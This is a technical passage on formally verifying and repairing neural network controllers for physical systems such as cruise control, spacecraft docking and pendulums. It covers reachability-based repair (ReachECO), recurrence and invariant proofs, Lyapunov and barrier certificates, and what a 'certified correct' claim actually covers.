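Sound sets can guide training without proving anything about the trained controller. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the target along a planned path. At each step they compute a set of states from which some permitted action leads safely into the next set, whatever the disturbance. They then train a network to steer towards the centres of these sets. The sets prove that a suitable action exists, but the network may choose a different one, so they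 give a statistical guarantee for the network, based on sampled runs.

### Where the search gets stuck

Where the loss is flat, its gradient gives the search no direction to move in. The overlap between a box and the goal is zero whenever they do not touch, however far apart they are, so a loss based on overlap also needs a term for distance. In a program with several branches, a branch that the computed sets never enter has almost no influence on the loss, so the search gets almost no information about how to change that branch's coefficients. If the computed sets become infinite, the losses at θ + νω and θ − νω are both infinite, and their difference is undefined.

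The loss can also have local minima above zero. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle that stretches from −1 to 1 across a road running from −3 to 1.5. The parameter θ is the car's planned sideways position, and the computed set extends 0.3 to each side of it. The car can pass safely on the wide side, with θ between −2.7 and −1.3. A search that starts at θ = 0.2 moves toward the narrow side instead, because the nearer edge of the obstacle is there. It stops at θ = 1.25, where the set overlaps the obstacle by 0.05 and crosses the edge of the road by 0.05. Any small change makes one of these worse, so the loss stays at 0.05 even though a controller that can be proved safe exists.

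Wang and Zhu acknowledge that VEL may settle at a loss above zero, which they attribute to the undecidability of verification. In the car example, an ordinary local minimum is enough to explain it. The controller may even be correct, if the car's true spread is only 0.2 to each side and the rest of the computed spread is approximation error. An engineer can restart from a different controller, split the starting set or use a tighter verifier. Starting from a controller trained by reinforcement learning also helps, because trial and error may already have found the wide side of the road.

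Training can also fail when the objective is a weighted sum of penalties. The optimiser can leave some overlap with an obstacle if doing so reduces the distance to the goal, and Chaudhury and colleagues note that the trained controller may then violate the specification. In such cases, they suggest training separate controllers for different parts of the starting set.

Even a successful search can reduce the performance the controller had learned, because the loss that VEL minimises contains no reward. In the scalar example, let control effort be the sum of the squared actions, starting from x = 1. It is 0.31 at k = 0.5 and 0.42 at k = 0.6, so obtaining the proof takes about a third more effort. The correct gain that requires the least effort, about 0.37, would need only 0.19. Wang and Zhu's results table lists running times but no rewards, so it does not show how much performance their optimised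 controllers lost. Wendl and colleagues did find that one of their most robust drone controllers reached its goal later than an ordinary one.

CAROL keeps the reward in the objective and treats robustness as a constraint. During training, Yang and colleagues multiply the constraint violation by a factor that increases for as long as the violation lasts. As future work on VEL, Wang and Zhu propose following each reinforcement learning step with a correction that returns the controller to the set the verifier can prove safe.

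## Repairing a failed controller by constraint search

Every gradient step changes all of a controller's parameters, so a correction for one part of the state space can spoil correct behaviour elsewhere. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured this damage on a simulated underwater vehicle that must keep its distance from a pipe. They divided the possible starting states into 2,000 small regions. A verifier proved the vehicle's neural network controller correct on 141 of them, and test runs failed in 896. They then applied simulated annealing, which perturbed the network's parameters at random and kept mostly the changes that helped the failing regions. This removed the observed failures from 730 regions, but the verifier could no longer prove the controller correct on 9 of the 141.

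Their own method, ISAR, rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. On the underwater vehicle, it repaired as many regions as unprotected annealing and broke none. On a mountain car, it repaired fewer. ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions and broke none of the 366 verified ones, whereas unprotected annealing repaired 189 and broke 29. A region counts as repaired if 100 sampled runs from it succeed, which is weaker than a proof. For the underwater vehicle, the number of regions with a proof rose from 141 to 173.

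The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and change the controller's action only in the states that make the proof fail. Kresse and colleagues built ReachECO to do this. This is hard because the action may have to change in states that come well before the one where the violation occurs.

### Too late to brake

In their cruise control model, the state is the gap to the car in front, in metres, and the relative speed, which is negative while the gap is closing. Every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses a relative acceleration between −100 and 100 m/s², far beyond what any road car can do. Suppose the gap is 9 m, the relative speed is −40 m/s and the controller lets the car coast. The gap is 5 m at the next reading and 1 m at the one after, and the car crashes within the following 0.1 seconds. The table shows what full braking would achieve from each reading.

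| Gap when braking starts | Gap at the following readings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | crash |
| 5 | 1.5, −1 | crash |
| 9 | 5.5, 3, 1.5, 1 | stops closing with 1 m left |

Replacing either of the last two actions before the crash does not prevent it. At a closing speed of 40, the car needs 40²/200 = 8 m to match its leader's speed, so every state with that closing speed and a smaller gap is in the losing set, the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable.

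Roboticists call such states *inevitable collision states*, and a paper of that title defines them for robots among fixed or moving obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall. The cruise control model has a simple formula for its losing set, but most systems do not. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to tell accurately whether a given state is in the region of inevitable collision. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either too cautious or fail to guarantee safety.

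Some repair methods find earlier corrections by working with whole runs. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a trained controller with a safety controller that predicts trouble and takes over. It uses data from these interventions to adjust the trained controller, as little as possible, so that it needs fewer of them. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) starts from one observed failure and searches for a small set of the controller's responses to replace so that a simulation of that run succeeds. The guarantee covers only the simulated starting state. A run from a neighbouring state may still fail, or the repair may cause it to fail.

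### ReachECO step by step

ReachECO applies the same backward reasoning to sets of states. It needs a controller with one fixed action per cell. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) describes the type used in the experiments. Gradient methods train it, but the result is a logic circuit made mostly of small lookup tables. The circuit compares each measurement with a list of thresholds, and the intervals between thresholds form the cells. With 81 thresholds for each of its two variables, a cruise controller has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. On five standard simulated control tasks, including control of a humanoid, such circuits achieved rewards competitive with those of ordinary networks.

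The repair proceeds as follows.

1. Propagate the starting boxes forward one control period at a time, using a version of BBReach, a verifier from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022). A box fails if its computed path touches an unsafe state or its computed successors touch a state already known to be losing.
2. For each failing box, try other actions from a fixed list. An action qualifies only if it is safe for the whole box.
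3. If no action qualifies, go back to the box's predecessor and look for a safe continuation that is one period longer. Every box that an action can lead to must then have a safe action of its own. Repeat this until a continuation exists or the search has reached the start.
4. Give all the continuations found to a constraint solver, which chooses one action per cell.
5. Change the controller in those cells and resume the forward verification from the earliest period that the change affects.

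In the braking example, the forward pass fails at a gap of 1. The search finds nothing there or at a gap of 5, but succeeds at a gap of 9 with three periods of full braking. It also accepts two periods of braking followed by one of coasting, which leaves a gap of 1 at a closing speed of 20. That state is losing too, because the car needs 2 m to stop closing. Choosing this continuation would therefore make the forward pass fail again one period later. ReachECO limits such repetition by recording losing states. It adds a box to the record if every listed action takes that box into states already recorded.

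Step 4 is necessary because the search handles each failure separately, but a cell can have only one action. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and two failing boxes lie in the same cell. "Left" and "hard left" are safe from one box, and "hard left" and "right" are safe from the other. The solver can choose "hard left" for the cell because the search kept every safe option it found. If "right" were the only safe action from the second box, no action would be safe from both, and ReachECO would look for an earlier change that keeps one of the boxes out of the cell.

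The solver favours actions close to the original ones. Kresse and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even for simple finite games, so they stop the solver after 60 seconds and use the best solution it has found.

Some failures need no repair, because they come only from the extra states the verifier introduces when it merges boxes in the same cell. ReachECO therefore repeats a failing step without merging and discards the failure if it disappears.

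A small additional circuit applies the repair by recognising the repaired cells and adding a stored correction to the controller's output there. The output in every other cell is bit-for-bit identical to the original. A run that never enters a repaired cell is therefore unchanged, but a run that does enter one may then reach states it would not have reached before, and the new actions need their own proof.

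### What the theorems promise

The soundness theorem states that if ReachECO returns a controller certified for H periods, no run of the model from the starting set enters an unsafe state during those periods. H can be infinite if the computed sets stop spreading. The proof assumes that the enclosures contain every state the model can reach. For tasks with a goal region, the guarantee ends when a run enters the goal safely, and it does not ensure that every run gets there.

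The termination theorem assumes finitely many starting boxes, cells, actions and periods, and a solver that finds a solution whenever one exists. Each failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates, so each repair rules out at least one controller. The solver may drop an old constraint to resolve a conflict, but only in favour of one that reaches back to the start, and ReachECO keeps those permanently. There are finitely many controllers, so the process must end. However, with 6,724 cells and 12 actions to choose from in each, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time.

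Retraining has no comparable result. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied the usual cycle of finding a violation, retraining on it and checking again. They proved that the cycle ends for some simpler models and can run forever in a general setting, but could not settle whether it ends for neural networks.

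The completeness theorem is relative to both the verifier and the search. Suppose some controller on the same cells would pass the verifier for all T periods, without merging or entering any state that ReachECO has recorded as losing. If the search tries that controller's action at every box it reaches, ReachECO will return a certified controller, though perhaps a different one. An exhaustive search meets this condition, but Kresse and colleagues call it "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions to try. When ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist with finer cells, additional actions or tighter enclosures.

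### Cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers, each of which crashed in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 test runs. ReachECO repaired and certified all five. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 with the version of ReachECO that was given the losing set in advance. The reward is higher for gentle control and drops by 2,000 for a collision, so a repair that prevents crashes can easily raise the reward even though it makes the controller brake harder.

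Knowledge of the losing set greatly reduced the running time. For starting gaps of up to 30 m, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO kept no record of losing states. The average fell to 29 seconds when it built the record during the search, 11 seconds when it started with a partial record computed beforehand, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. With the exact set, one step of lookahead is always enough.

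For gaps of up to 100 m, the search without the exact set had to look at least 11 periods ahead. With 11 possible actions in each period, there are about 285 billion sequences, and the general search became infeasible. ReachECO succeeded in 19 seconds when full braking was the only alternative action. That restriction rules out no solutions on this task, because full braking avoids a collision whenever any action can. Few tasks have such an obvious emergency action, however.

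The table compares methods on the larger starting region. The last column gives the share of states in which the controller's action changed.

| Method | Exact losing set given | Time | Certified | States changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | yes | 8% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | 19 s | yes | 13% |
| Retraining of the cell-based controllers | yes | 25 s | yes | 97% |
| Retraining of a ReLU network | yes | 1,760 s | yes | 48% |
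| REASSURE, a local patch for a ReLU network | yes | 88 s | no | 1% |
| STLGym, further reinforcement learning | no | 47 s | no | 41% |

REASSURE changed the fewest states, but the verifier could not handle the patched network, so whether that repair is safe is unknown. The STLGym controllers still crashed in sampled runs. Kresse and colleagues assembled the retraining procedures themselves, and the ReLU network was already safer than most of the cell-based controllers, so the times are only a rough guide. Averaged over all states, the retrained ReLU networks deviated from the original as much as ReachECO's controllers did, by 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1. ReachECO's clearer advantage is that it changes fewer states, mostly near the edge of the losing set.

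### Docking and steering

Docking2D is the spacecraft docking task from the annual verification competition, in which the speed limit depends on distance. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entry in 2025 certified the benchmark's full starting region. ReachECO certified three cell-based controllers from a larger starting region, over more than 850 control periods, in 15 to 65 minutes. This does not solve the competition's problem, because ReachECO's controllers are different and of a type that is easier to verify.

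One controller needed no changes and another needed five. The third had failed in about a quarter of the test runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its roughly 689 million cells. That is less than 0.001%, but the total includes many cells that no run from the starting region visits. The patch for the changed cells still needed about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller itself. A patch that ignored reachability and corrected every safe cell with a possible unsafe successor would have needed at least 120,000.

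In Car2D, a car steers past two obstacles. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials, but the verifier found a possible violation after three periods. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The whole repair took 42 seconds.

Sampled runs hardly ever visited some of the repaired cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Equally, the verifier may have reported a violation only because its enclosures were loose. In that case, ReachECO changed a correct controller to pass verification, which gradient search can also do.

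### Dimension and horizon

These systems have two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge. With 162 intervals per variable, as in the docking controllers, a drone with 12 state variables would have more than 10²⁶ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells that its computed sets enter, but those sets become larger and looser as variables are added. Long horizons take a lot of computation when a mistake leads to a violation only many periods later and the losing set is unknown.

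The enclosures are also fairly coarse, and each benchmark has its own. Kresse and colleagues say they used generative AI tools to help derive the first versions of the bounds on motion between readings, then reviewed those bounds themselves. A new machine would need new bounds, and an error in them would invalidate the certificate.

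## Guarantees without a time limit

A certificate for 850 control periods, roughly the length of ReachECO's docking proofs, does not cover the 851st. Extending the horizon only delays the point where the guarantee ends, and the computed sets tend to become looser over longer runs. A cruise controller or a balancing robot has no natural last step. A finite computation can still cover all future time if it proves that the system keeps returning to states already analysed.

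### Returning to the same region

Wang and Zhu do this with an ordinary rollout specification in which the start and the target are the same region R:

R reach R ensuring φ2.

The verifier proves that every rollout starting in R stays safe for T steps and is in R at step T. Since the state at step T is also a permitted start, the same proof applies to the next T steps. By induction, every rollout from R is safe forever and is in R at every multiple of T.

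In between, the state may leave R. Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks it by 20% at each step, and let R be the square with corners at (±1, ±1). After one step, each corner lies on an axis, 1.13 from the origin and outside the square. After two steps, the square has rotated by 90 degrees and is 0.64 times its original size, so it fits inside R. The specification therefore fails with T = 1, but holds with T = 2 if the states outside the square are safe.

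Wang and Zhu proved recurrence for three of their benchmarks. For the oscillator, they combined two specifications: the first requires the state to go from the starting box past the obstacle to the target, and the second requires it to return to the target after starting there. The pendulum may swing out of its region but must stay upright, with an angle below 90 degrees.

| System | State variables | Region R | Verifying the final program | Whole search |
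|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | both within 0.1 of zero | 0.95 s | not needed |
| Oscillator | 2 | both within 0.05 of zero | 1.7 s | 25.7 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | all within 0.1 of zero | 0.9 s | 150.9 s |

For the pendulum, one of the two network verifiers also proved a neural network controller, in 57 seconds.

The induction works only if the equations of motion and the controller are the same at step T as at step 0. If the controller has a memory or a clock, the engineer has to include it in the state and in R. Resources that run out are harder to handle, because the amount used only grows. The system cannot keep returning to a region that limits total fuel use, so this kind of proof cannot show that a machine with a finite tank runs forever.

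All rollouts must also be back in R at the same step. The induction would still work under a looser rule that let each rollout return at its own time, up to step T, and start its next cycle from there, but only if every return happened at a control instant. If a rollout returned between control instants, the controller would still be holding an old action, and the proof for R assumes an action chosen in R.

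### Sets that stop spreading

Recurrence requires the engineer to choose R in advance. A verifier can instead search the sets it already computes for a suitable region. Suppose the set for reading k + 1 lies inside the set for reading k. Every state in set k has its successor in set k + 1, and therefore in set k. A run that is in set k at one reading is in it at every later reading, which makes set k an inductive invariant.

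ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, applies this test after each period that passes verification. The test also requires every path computed so far, including the one from set k to set k + 1, to avoid the unsafe states. Each later period starts in set k, so that path covers all of them. The argument holds for every state in the sets, including any that no run visits.

Even exact sets can fail the test. For the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x with x starting in [0.8, 1], the next sets are [0.4, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.25]. Each lies entirely below the one before, so no set ever contains its successor. Widening the starting set to [−1, 1] makes the next set [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside the starting set, so the test succeeds immediately.

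Chaudhury and colleagues trained a controller to make the test succeed. Their unicycle, which has three state variables, again had to drive past two obstacles to a goal. From step 22 onwards, an extra term in the loss penalised any change in the upper and lower bounds of the computed boxes from one step to the next. After 16,400 rounds of training, box 23 lay inside box 22. Every run from the starting set is in box 22 at step 22, so it stays there for ever.

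The proof guarantees only that the vehicle stays in box 22, which is larger than the goal. The goal is a square with sides of length 1 around (12, 0), while the box extends from 8.4 to 13.9 in one direction and from −0.55 to 0.46 in the other. The box contains most of the goal, but the vehicle may keep driving in and out of the goal itself. Chaudhury and colleagues describe one successful training run, which is not enough to estimate a success rate.

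The penalty also differs from the required property, which is that the second box lies inside the first. A box that moves from [0, 1] to [0.01, 1.01] has a penalty of only 0.02 even though it is not contained in the original, while one that shrinks to [0.3, 0.7] is contained and has a penalty of 0.6. Training with the penalty makes containment more likely, but a separate check has to confirm it.

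### Lyapunov functions

Recurrence and fixed points both require the verifier to propagate sets of states through the closed loop for many steps. A certificate function avoids this by assigning a number to every state and satisfying a condition on how that number changes in a single step. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls the conditions on such a function a "proof rule". Each kind of specification needs its own proof rule.

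A Lyapunov function V proves that runs converge to an equilibrium x*, a state in which the closed loop stays at rest. It works like a store of energy that the system keeps losing:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state.
- V(x⁺) < V(x) for every state except x*, where x⁺ is the next state.

For x⁺ = 0.5x, the function V(x) = x² satisfies all three conditions. It is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, and V(x⁺) = 0.25x², so each step reduces V by three quarters. After n steps, V is 0.25ⁿ times its starting value, so x converges to 0. This system uses the controller with k = 0.5 from the verifier's scalar example, for which interval arithmetic could not prove arrival after two steps.

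Most nonlinear systems satisfy the third condition only near the equilibrium. For example, in x⁺ = 0.5x + x³ the state x = 0.9 moves to about 1.18, and V = x² rises. An engineer who checks the box from −1 to 1 would therefore reject V, although many runs inside that box do converge. Li and colleagues check a weaker condition at every x in the box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [ V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box ].

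States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass automatically. From any other state, V must fall by at least the fraction κ, so V stays below ρ and the next state passes the same check. The next state must also be in the box, because the check doesn't cover V outside it. In the example, the condition holds with ρ = 0.4 and κ = 0.19, which proves convergence from every x between −0.63 and 0.63. The true region of attraction, the set of starting states from which runs converge, extends to about ±0.71.

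A disturbance can prevent convergence to a single point, but the same method can still bound the state. Li and colleagues allow V(x⁺) to exceed (1 − κ)V(x) by at most v, where v bounds the effect of the disturbance in one step. If v/κ ≤ ρ, V never exceeds ρ in a run that starts with V ≤ ρ. For x⁺ = 0.5x + d with d between −0.1 and 0.1, the function V = |x| gives κ = 0.5 and v = 0.1, so every interval [−ρ, ρ] with ρ ≥ 0.2 is invariant.

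For a differential equation, the third condition becomes V̇ < 0, where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a run. This condition usually assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. For example, if ẋ = u and u = −50x, then V = x² gives V̇ = −100x², which proves convergence. But if the controller reads the state every 0.05 s and holds its action between readings, then x⁺ = x − 2.5x = −1.5x, and the state grows without limit. A continuous-time certificate therefore does not cover the sampled closed loop that Wang and Zhu verify.

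### Barrier functions and reaching a goal

A barrier function B proves safety without proving convergence. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, state three conditions for continuous time:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A run would have to take B from zero to a positive value to become unsafe, but B is falling whenever it equals zero. For example, if ẋ = −x, runs start with |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe, then B(x) = x² − 2 works. It is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe states, and where it equals zero, Ḃ = −2x² = −4.

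B must also be positive in every state from which the closed loop will later become unsafe, such as one where a car is already too close to brake in time. Constructing a barrier function therefore involves finding a boundary that encloses the losing set.

In discrete time a run can jump over the line B = 0, so checking that line is not enough. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use conditions that cover whole regions and prove "reach while avoiding" with a single function:

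- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state, where α > β.
- From every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in one step.

If V is never lower than m, a run can take at most (β − m)/ε steps outside the goal, because any more would push V below m. With β = 1, m = 0 and ε = 0.01, the run reaches the goal within 100 steps. V stays at or below β throughout, so the run never enters an unsafe state.

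The fixed drop ε is essential because, without it, V can fall at every step and the system may still never reach the goal. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5, x starts at 2 and the goal is x ≤ 0.5, then V = x falls at every step, but x approaches 1 and stays outside the goal.

These conditions don't restrict what happens after the run enters the goal region. A recurrence proof for that region can provide the missing guarantee. Edwards and colleagues instead offer a certificate for tasks in which the run must reach a goal and then stay forever in a larger final region around it.

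### Searching for a controller and a certificate together

With a certificate function, the search has to find that function's parameters, c, as well as the controller's parameters θ:

there exist θ and c such that, for every x in the region, π_θ and V_c satisfy the conditions at x.

Edwards and colleagues represent both functions as neural networks and train them together. Counterexample-guided synthesis handles "there exist" and "for every" in alternation.

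1. Sample some states and train both networks until the conditions hold at the samples.
2. Ask a solver for a state in the region where a condition fails.
3. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop.
4. Otherwise add the violating state to the samples and return to step 1.

The solver is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers have solutions. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the query with a two-neuron network,

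g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5.

To prove that g is never negative for x ≥ 0, one queries the solver for an x ≥ 0 with g(x) < 0, and it returns "unsatisfiable". A sound solver returns this only if no such x exists, so the result proves the claim for all infinitely many values of x. In the synthesis loop, the same result proves that the certificate's conditions hold throughout the region. The proof is valid regardless of how the networks were trained or how few samples were used.

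The loop itself may never end, as a system with one parameter shows. Let x⁺ = x + x³ − kx for x between −1 and 1, with V = x² fixed. V falls at a given x other than 0 exactly when

x² < k < 2 + x²,

so every k above 1 and up to 2 is correct. Suppose the first sample is x = 0.5 and the learner picks k = 0.5. The solver returns x = 0.9, where k must exceed 0.81, and the learner picks 0.82. The solver returns x = 0.95, and the learner picks 0.91. If the learner always makes the smallest change that satisfies the samples, and the solver never happens to return 1 or −1 exactly, k creeps towards 1 without passing it.

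A learner that picks the middle of the permitted range does much better. The first sample allows k between 0.25 and 2.25, and the midpoint, 1.25, is correct. Each refuted midpoint removes at least half of the remaining range but none of the correct values, which form a range of length 1. A search that starts with a range of length 8 therefore has at most three refutations. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) examines how the choice of candidate affects the set of parameters that remain. For neural networks, the permitted parameters generally have no such simple shape, and retraining on a new point can spoil the fit at an old one. There may also be no suitable pair of networks of the chosen size.

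In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a current version of the loop for continuous time. The training loss is a weighted sum of two averages over the sampled states,

max(0, ε‖x‖² − V(x))  and  max(0, V̇(x) + ε‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium and ε sets a margin. Both are zero at a state where V is large enough and falls fast enough. They first train V to resemble a simple bowl, β‖x‖², because starting both networks from random parameters may prevent training from converging. Then they look for violations with cheap methods, such as following the gradient of the loss uphill, and call the solver only when these find nothing.

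Li and colleagues object that counterexample-guided training needs such special starting points and often produces networks that are hard to verify. They instead divide the region into boxes, use their verifier to compute a lower bound for the condition on each box, and train the networks to raise any bounds below zero. If training cannot raise a bound far enough, they split the box. On a planar drone model, the resulting networks were five times faster to verify than those from counterexample-guided training.

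Some methods look for a certificate function without a controller. A control Lyapunov function V proves that every state has some action that makes V fall, and the machine can then find such an action at each step by solving a small optimisation problem. Ravanbakhsh's thesis develops this approach, which avoids committing to one form of controller but requires the machine to solve the optimisation problem in time.

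### Trouble near the equilibrium

At the equilibrium both V and its change are zero, so a solver that works with intervals cannot prove a strict inequality there. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x and V = x², the change in V is 0.25x² − x², and interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 0.25b² − a² on an interval [a, b] of positive numbers. On [0.6, 1] this bound is −0.11, so the proof succeeds. On [0.4, 1] it is 0.09, so the solver has to split the interval. Ten intervals, each ending just below twice its starting point, cover everything from 0.001 to 1. But on [0, b] the bound is 0.25b², which is positive however small b is.

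Simplifying the expression to −0.75x² would solve the problem here, but a network can't be simplified this way. In Hu and colleagues' method, the solver stops cutting at a minimum width and reports the remaining piece as a violation. The report may be false, so they sample states around the piece and add only those that really violate a condition.

One way around the difficulty is a small tolerance. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues test in effect whether

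V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

If runs stay in the tested region, this brings V arbitrarily close to 0.00001 or below, but it doesn't prove that V reaches zero. Without the factor 0.9, the condition would be V(x⁺) < V(x) + 0.000001, and V could rise by almost a millionth at every step forever.

For continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out the centre and check only states with V between c₁ and c₂. If V̇ ≤ −κV there, and no run can leave the box while V ≤ c₂, then every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, that is about 9.2 seconds. This is enough for many machines, since sensor noise would prevent exact convergence anyway.

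Hu and colleagues prove convergence to the point itself by treating the centre separately. Inside a small ball, the linear part of the motion dominates. Take ẋ = −x + x², for which V = x² gives

V̇ = −2x² + 2x³ ≤ −(2 − 2|x|)x².

The right-hand side is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0, so runs that start in this interval converge. In several dimensions, researchers linearise the system at the equilibrium, find a quadratic function that decreases along the linear system's trajectories, and calculate the distance from the equilibrium within which the nonlinear terms cannot reverse that decrease. If the ball that the solver left out fits well within that distance, the two proofs together establish convergence.

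One step in the calculation is unproven. It needs an upper bound on the curvature throughout the ball, but Hu and colleagues use the largest value at densely sampled points, and the curvature could be larger between those points. A verifier that bounds derivatives over whole boxes, as Li and colleagues' tool does, could supply a rigorous bound.

### Horizon, cost and guesswork

Step-by-step reachability passes its sets through the controller once per period, so the computation and the errors both grow with the horizon. Mandal and colleagues note a similar computational burden for network verifiers that handle time by copying the network for every step. A certificate condition involves only one step, whatever the horizon, so errors do not accumulate.

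However, the certificate conditions have to hold throughout a region, including states that no run from the starting set would visit. Covering the region with boxes becomes impractical as state variables are added, whereas a reachability program follows only a narrow tube of states. To reduce the burden, Mandal and colleagues train a sequence of certificates for one task instead of a single certificate for the whole state space. They report verified certificates for a spacecraft controller that must reach its destination while obeying a nonlinear speed limit. Recurrence and fixed-point proofs also follow only a narrow tube, and they need only enough steps for the sets to return or stop spreading.

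A reachability proof requires finding only the controller. A recurrence proof also requires a region and a return time, and a certificate proof requires a whole function with its own parameters. Edwards and colleagues note that a barrier function exists for every safe system. However, it may not have the shape the engineer chose for B, so a search can fail because of a bad controller, an unsuitable shape for B or a weak solver.

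A certificate with an unlimited horizon is also not stronger in every respect. For example, V = x² proves that the system x⁺ = 0.5x converges to zero from any start, but from x = 1 the state takes seven steps to come within 0.01 of zero. A rollout specification that requires the state to be that close at step 5 is therefore false.

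## What "certified correct" claims, and what falls short of it

A certificate for one claim can be worthless for a closely related one, so "certified correct" means little until someone fills in the details. In full, the claim is:

this controller, in this model, from every state in this starting set, satisfies this specification over this horizon, provided that the verifier is sound.

Wang and Zhu's oscillator certificate, for example, covers one blended nine-parameter program acting on an oscillator modelled by Van der Pol's equations. From every starting state in one small box, the modelled oscillator avoids the obstacle for 6 seconds and ends in the target.

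### Changing one part at a time

For the scalar system x⁺ = x − kx with k = 0.7 and starts between 0.8 and 1, interval arithmetic encloses the state after two steps in [−0.208, 0.37]. This proves that the state reaches the target [−0.4, 0.4] from every such start. Each row of the table changes only one part of that claim, to show how much depends on that part.

| Part | Changed to | New claim |
|---|---|---|
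| Controller | k = 0.3 | false: from x = 1 the state ends at 0.49 |
| Model | a disturbance of up to 0.3 at every step | false: the state can end at 0.48 |
| Starting set | 0.8 to 5 | false: from x = 5 the state ends at 0.45 |
| Specification | target [−0.05, 0.05] | false: every run ends between 0.072 and 0.09 |
| Horizon | three steps | true, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.467, 0.516] and cannot prove it |

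Some changes to the specification need no new proof. A certificate for a starting box also covers any box inside it, and a proof of arrival in one target covers any target that contains it. Changing the horizon may require a new proof. Safety for 6 seconds implies safety for 3, but a trajectory that is in the target at 6 seconds may be outside it at 3 or 7.

The table omits soundness because it is a property of the verifier, not the closed loop. If the verifier has a bug, the claim may still be true, but the verdict is no longer a reason to believe it.

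### Correct, certified and refuted

A proof certifies that a controller is correct, and a single genuine violation shows that it is not. Some controllers are correct even though the engineer has neither a proof nor a violation. The controller in the last row of the table is one example, since it reaches a final state below 0.03 from every start.

Wang and Zhu's network results suggest that such cases are common. On four of the 14 benchmarks, one of the two network verifiers returned "Unknown" and the other proved the property, so it would have been wrong to read "Unknown" as "unsafe". Verisig failed on the pendulum and on B2, a small test system, and ReachNN* failed on adaptive cruise control and on the time-limited version of the cart on a spring.

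It can still be sensible to require a proof before running any controller on a real machine, but the lack of a proof isn't evidence of danger. The Car2D controller that ReachECO repaired after 1,000 clean runs may have been faulty or correct. A better verifier can settle such a case later, whereas a valid certificate or refutation holds as long as no part of the claim changes.

### True claims with little content

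Wang and colleagues' certificate covers 60% of the oscillator's starting box. The controller works from every state in that part, and the proof leaves the rest open. The 60% is a share of the starting states, not the controller's probability of success, which depends on where the machine starts. That probability is at least 60% if the starting point is uniformly random over the original box, but the certificate gives no guarantee if the machine always starts in the discarded strip.

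Shrinking the starting set far enough makes any controller correct. If no state satisfies φI, there are no rollouts to check, so "every rollout satisfies ψ" is vacuously true. An engineer can describe an empty set by accident, for example by typing −0.49 ≤ x₁ ≤ −0.51 instead of −0.51 ≤ x₁ ≤ −0.49. A report of a verified controller should therefore give the size of the starting set, and the engineer should confirm that the set contains at least one state from which the machine will start.

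A specification without a goal can be almost as empty. If the oscillator only has to avoid its obstacle, a controller that does nothing can be proved correct for all time. The squared distance from the origin is at least 0.48 everywhere in the starting box and at most 0.2125 everywhere in the obstacle. Without control, its value can fall only while x₁ is outside the range from −1 to 1, where the squared distance is greater than 1. It therefore never drops below 0.48, and the state never reaches the obstacle.

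How hard it is to satisfy a safety condition alone depends on the machine. The cart-pole benchmark also has no goal, but a controller that does nothing lets the pole fall. Four of Wang and Zhu's other benchmarks have a goal and no safety condition, so their certificates allow the system to pass through any state on the way to the goal.

A goal can also be present and add nothing. In Wang and Zhu's printed table, the adaptive cruise control benchmark has these conditions:

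- Goal, for the last state: −x₁ + x₄ − 102 ≤ 0.
- Safety, for every state: −x₁ + 1.4x₂ + x₄ + 10 ≤ 0.

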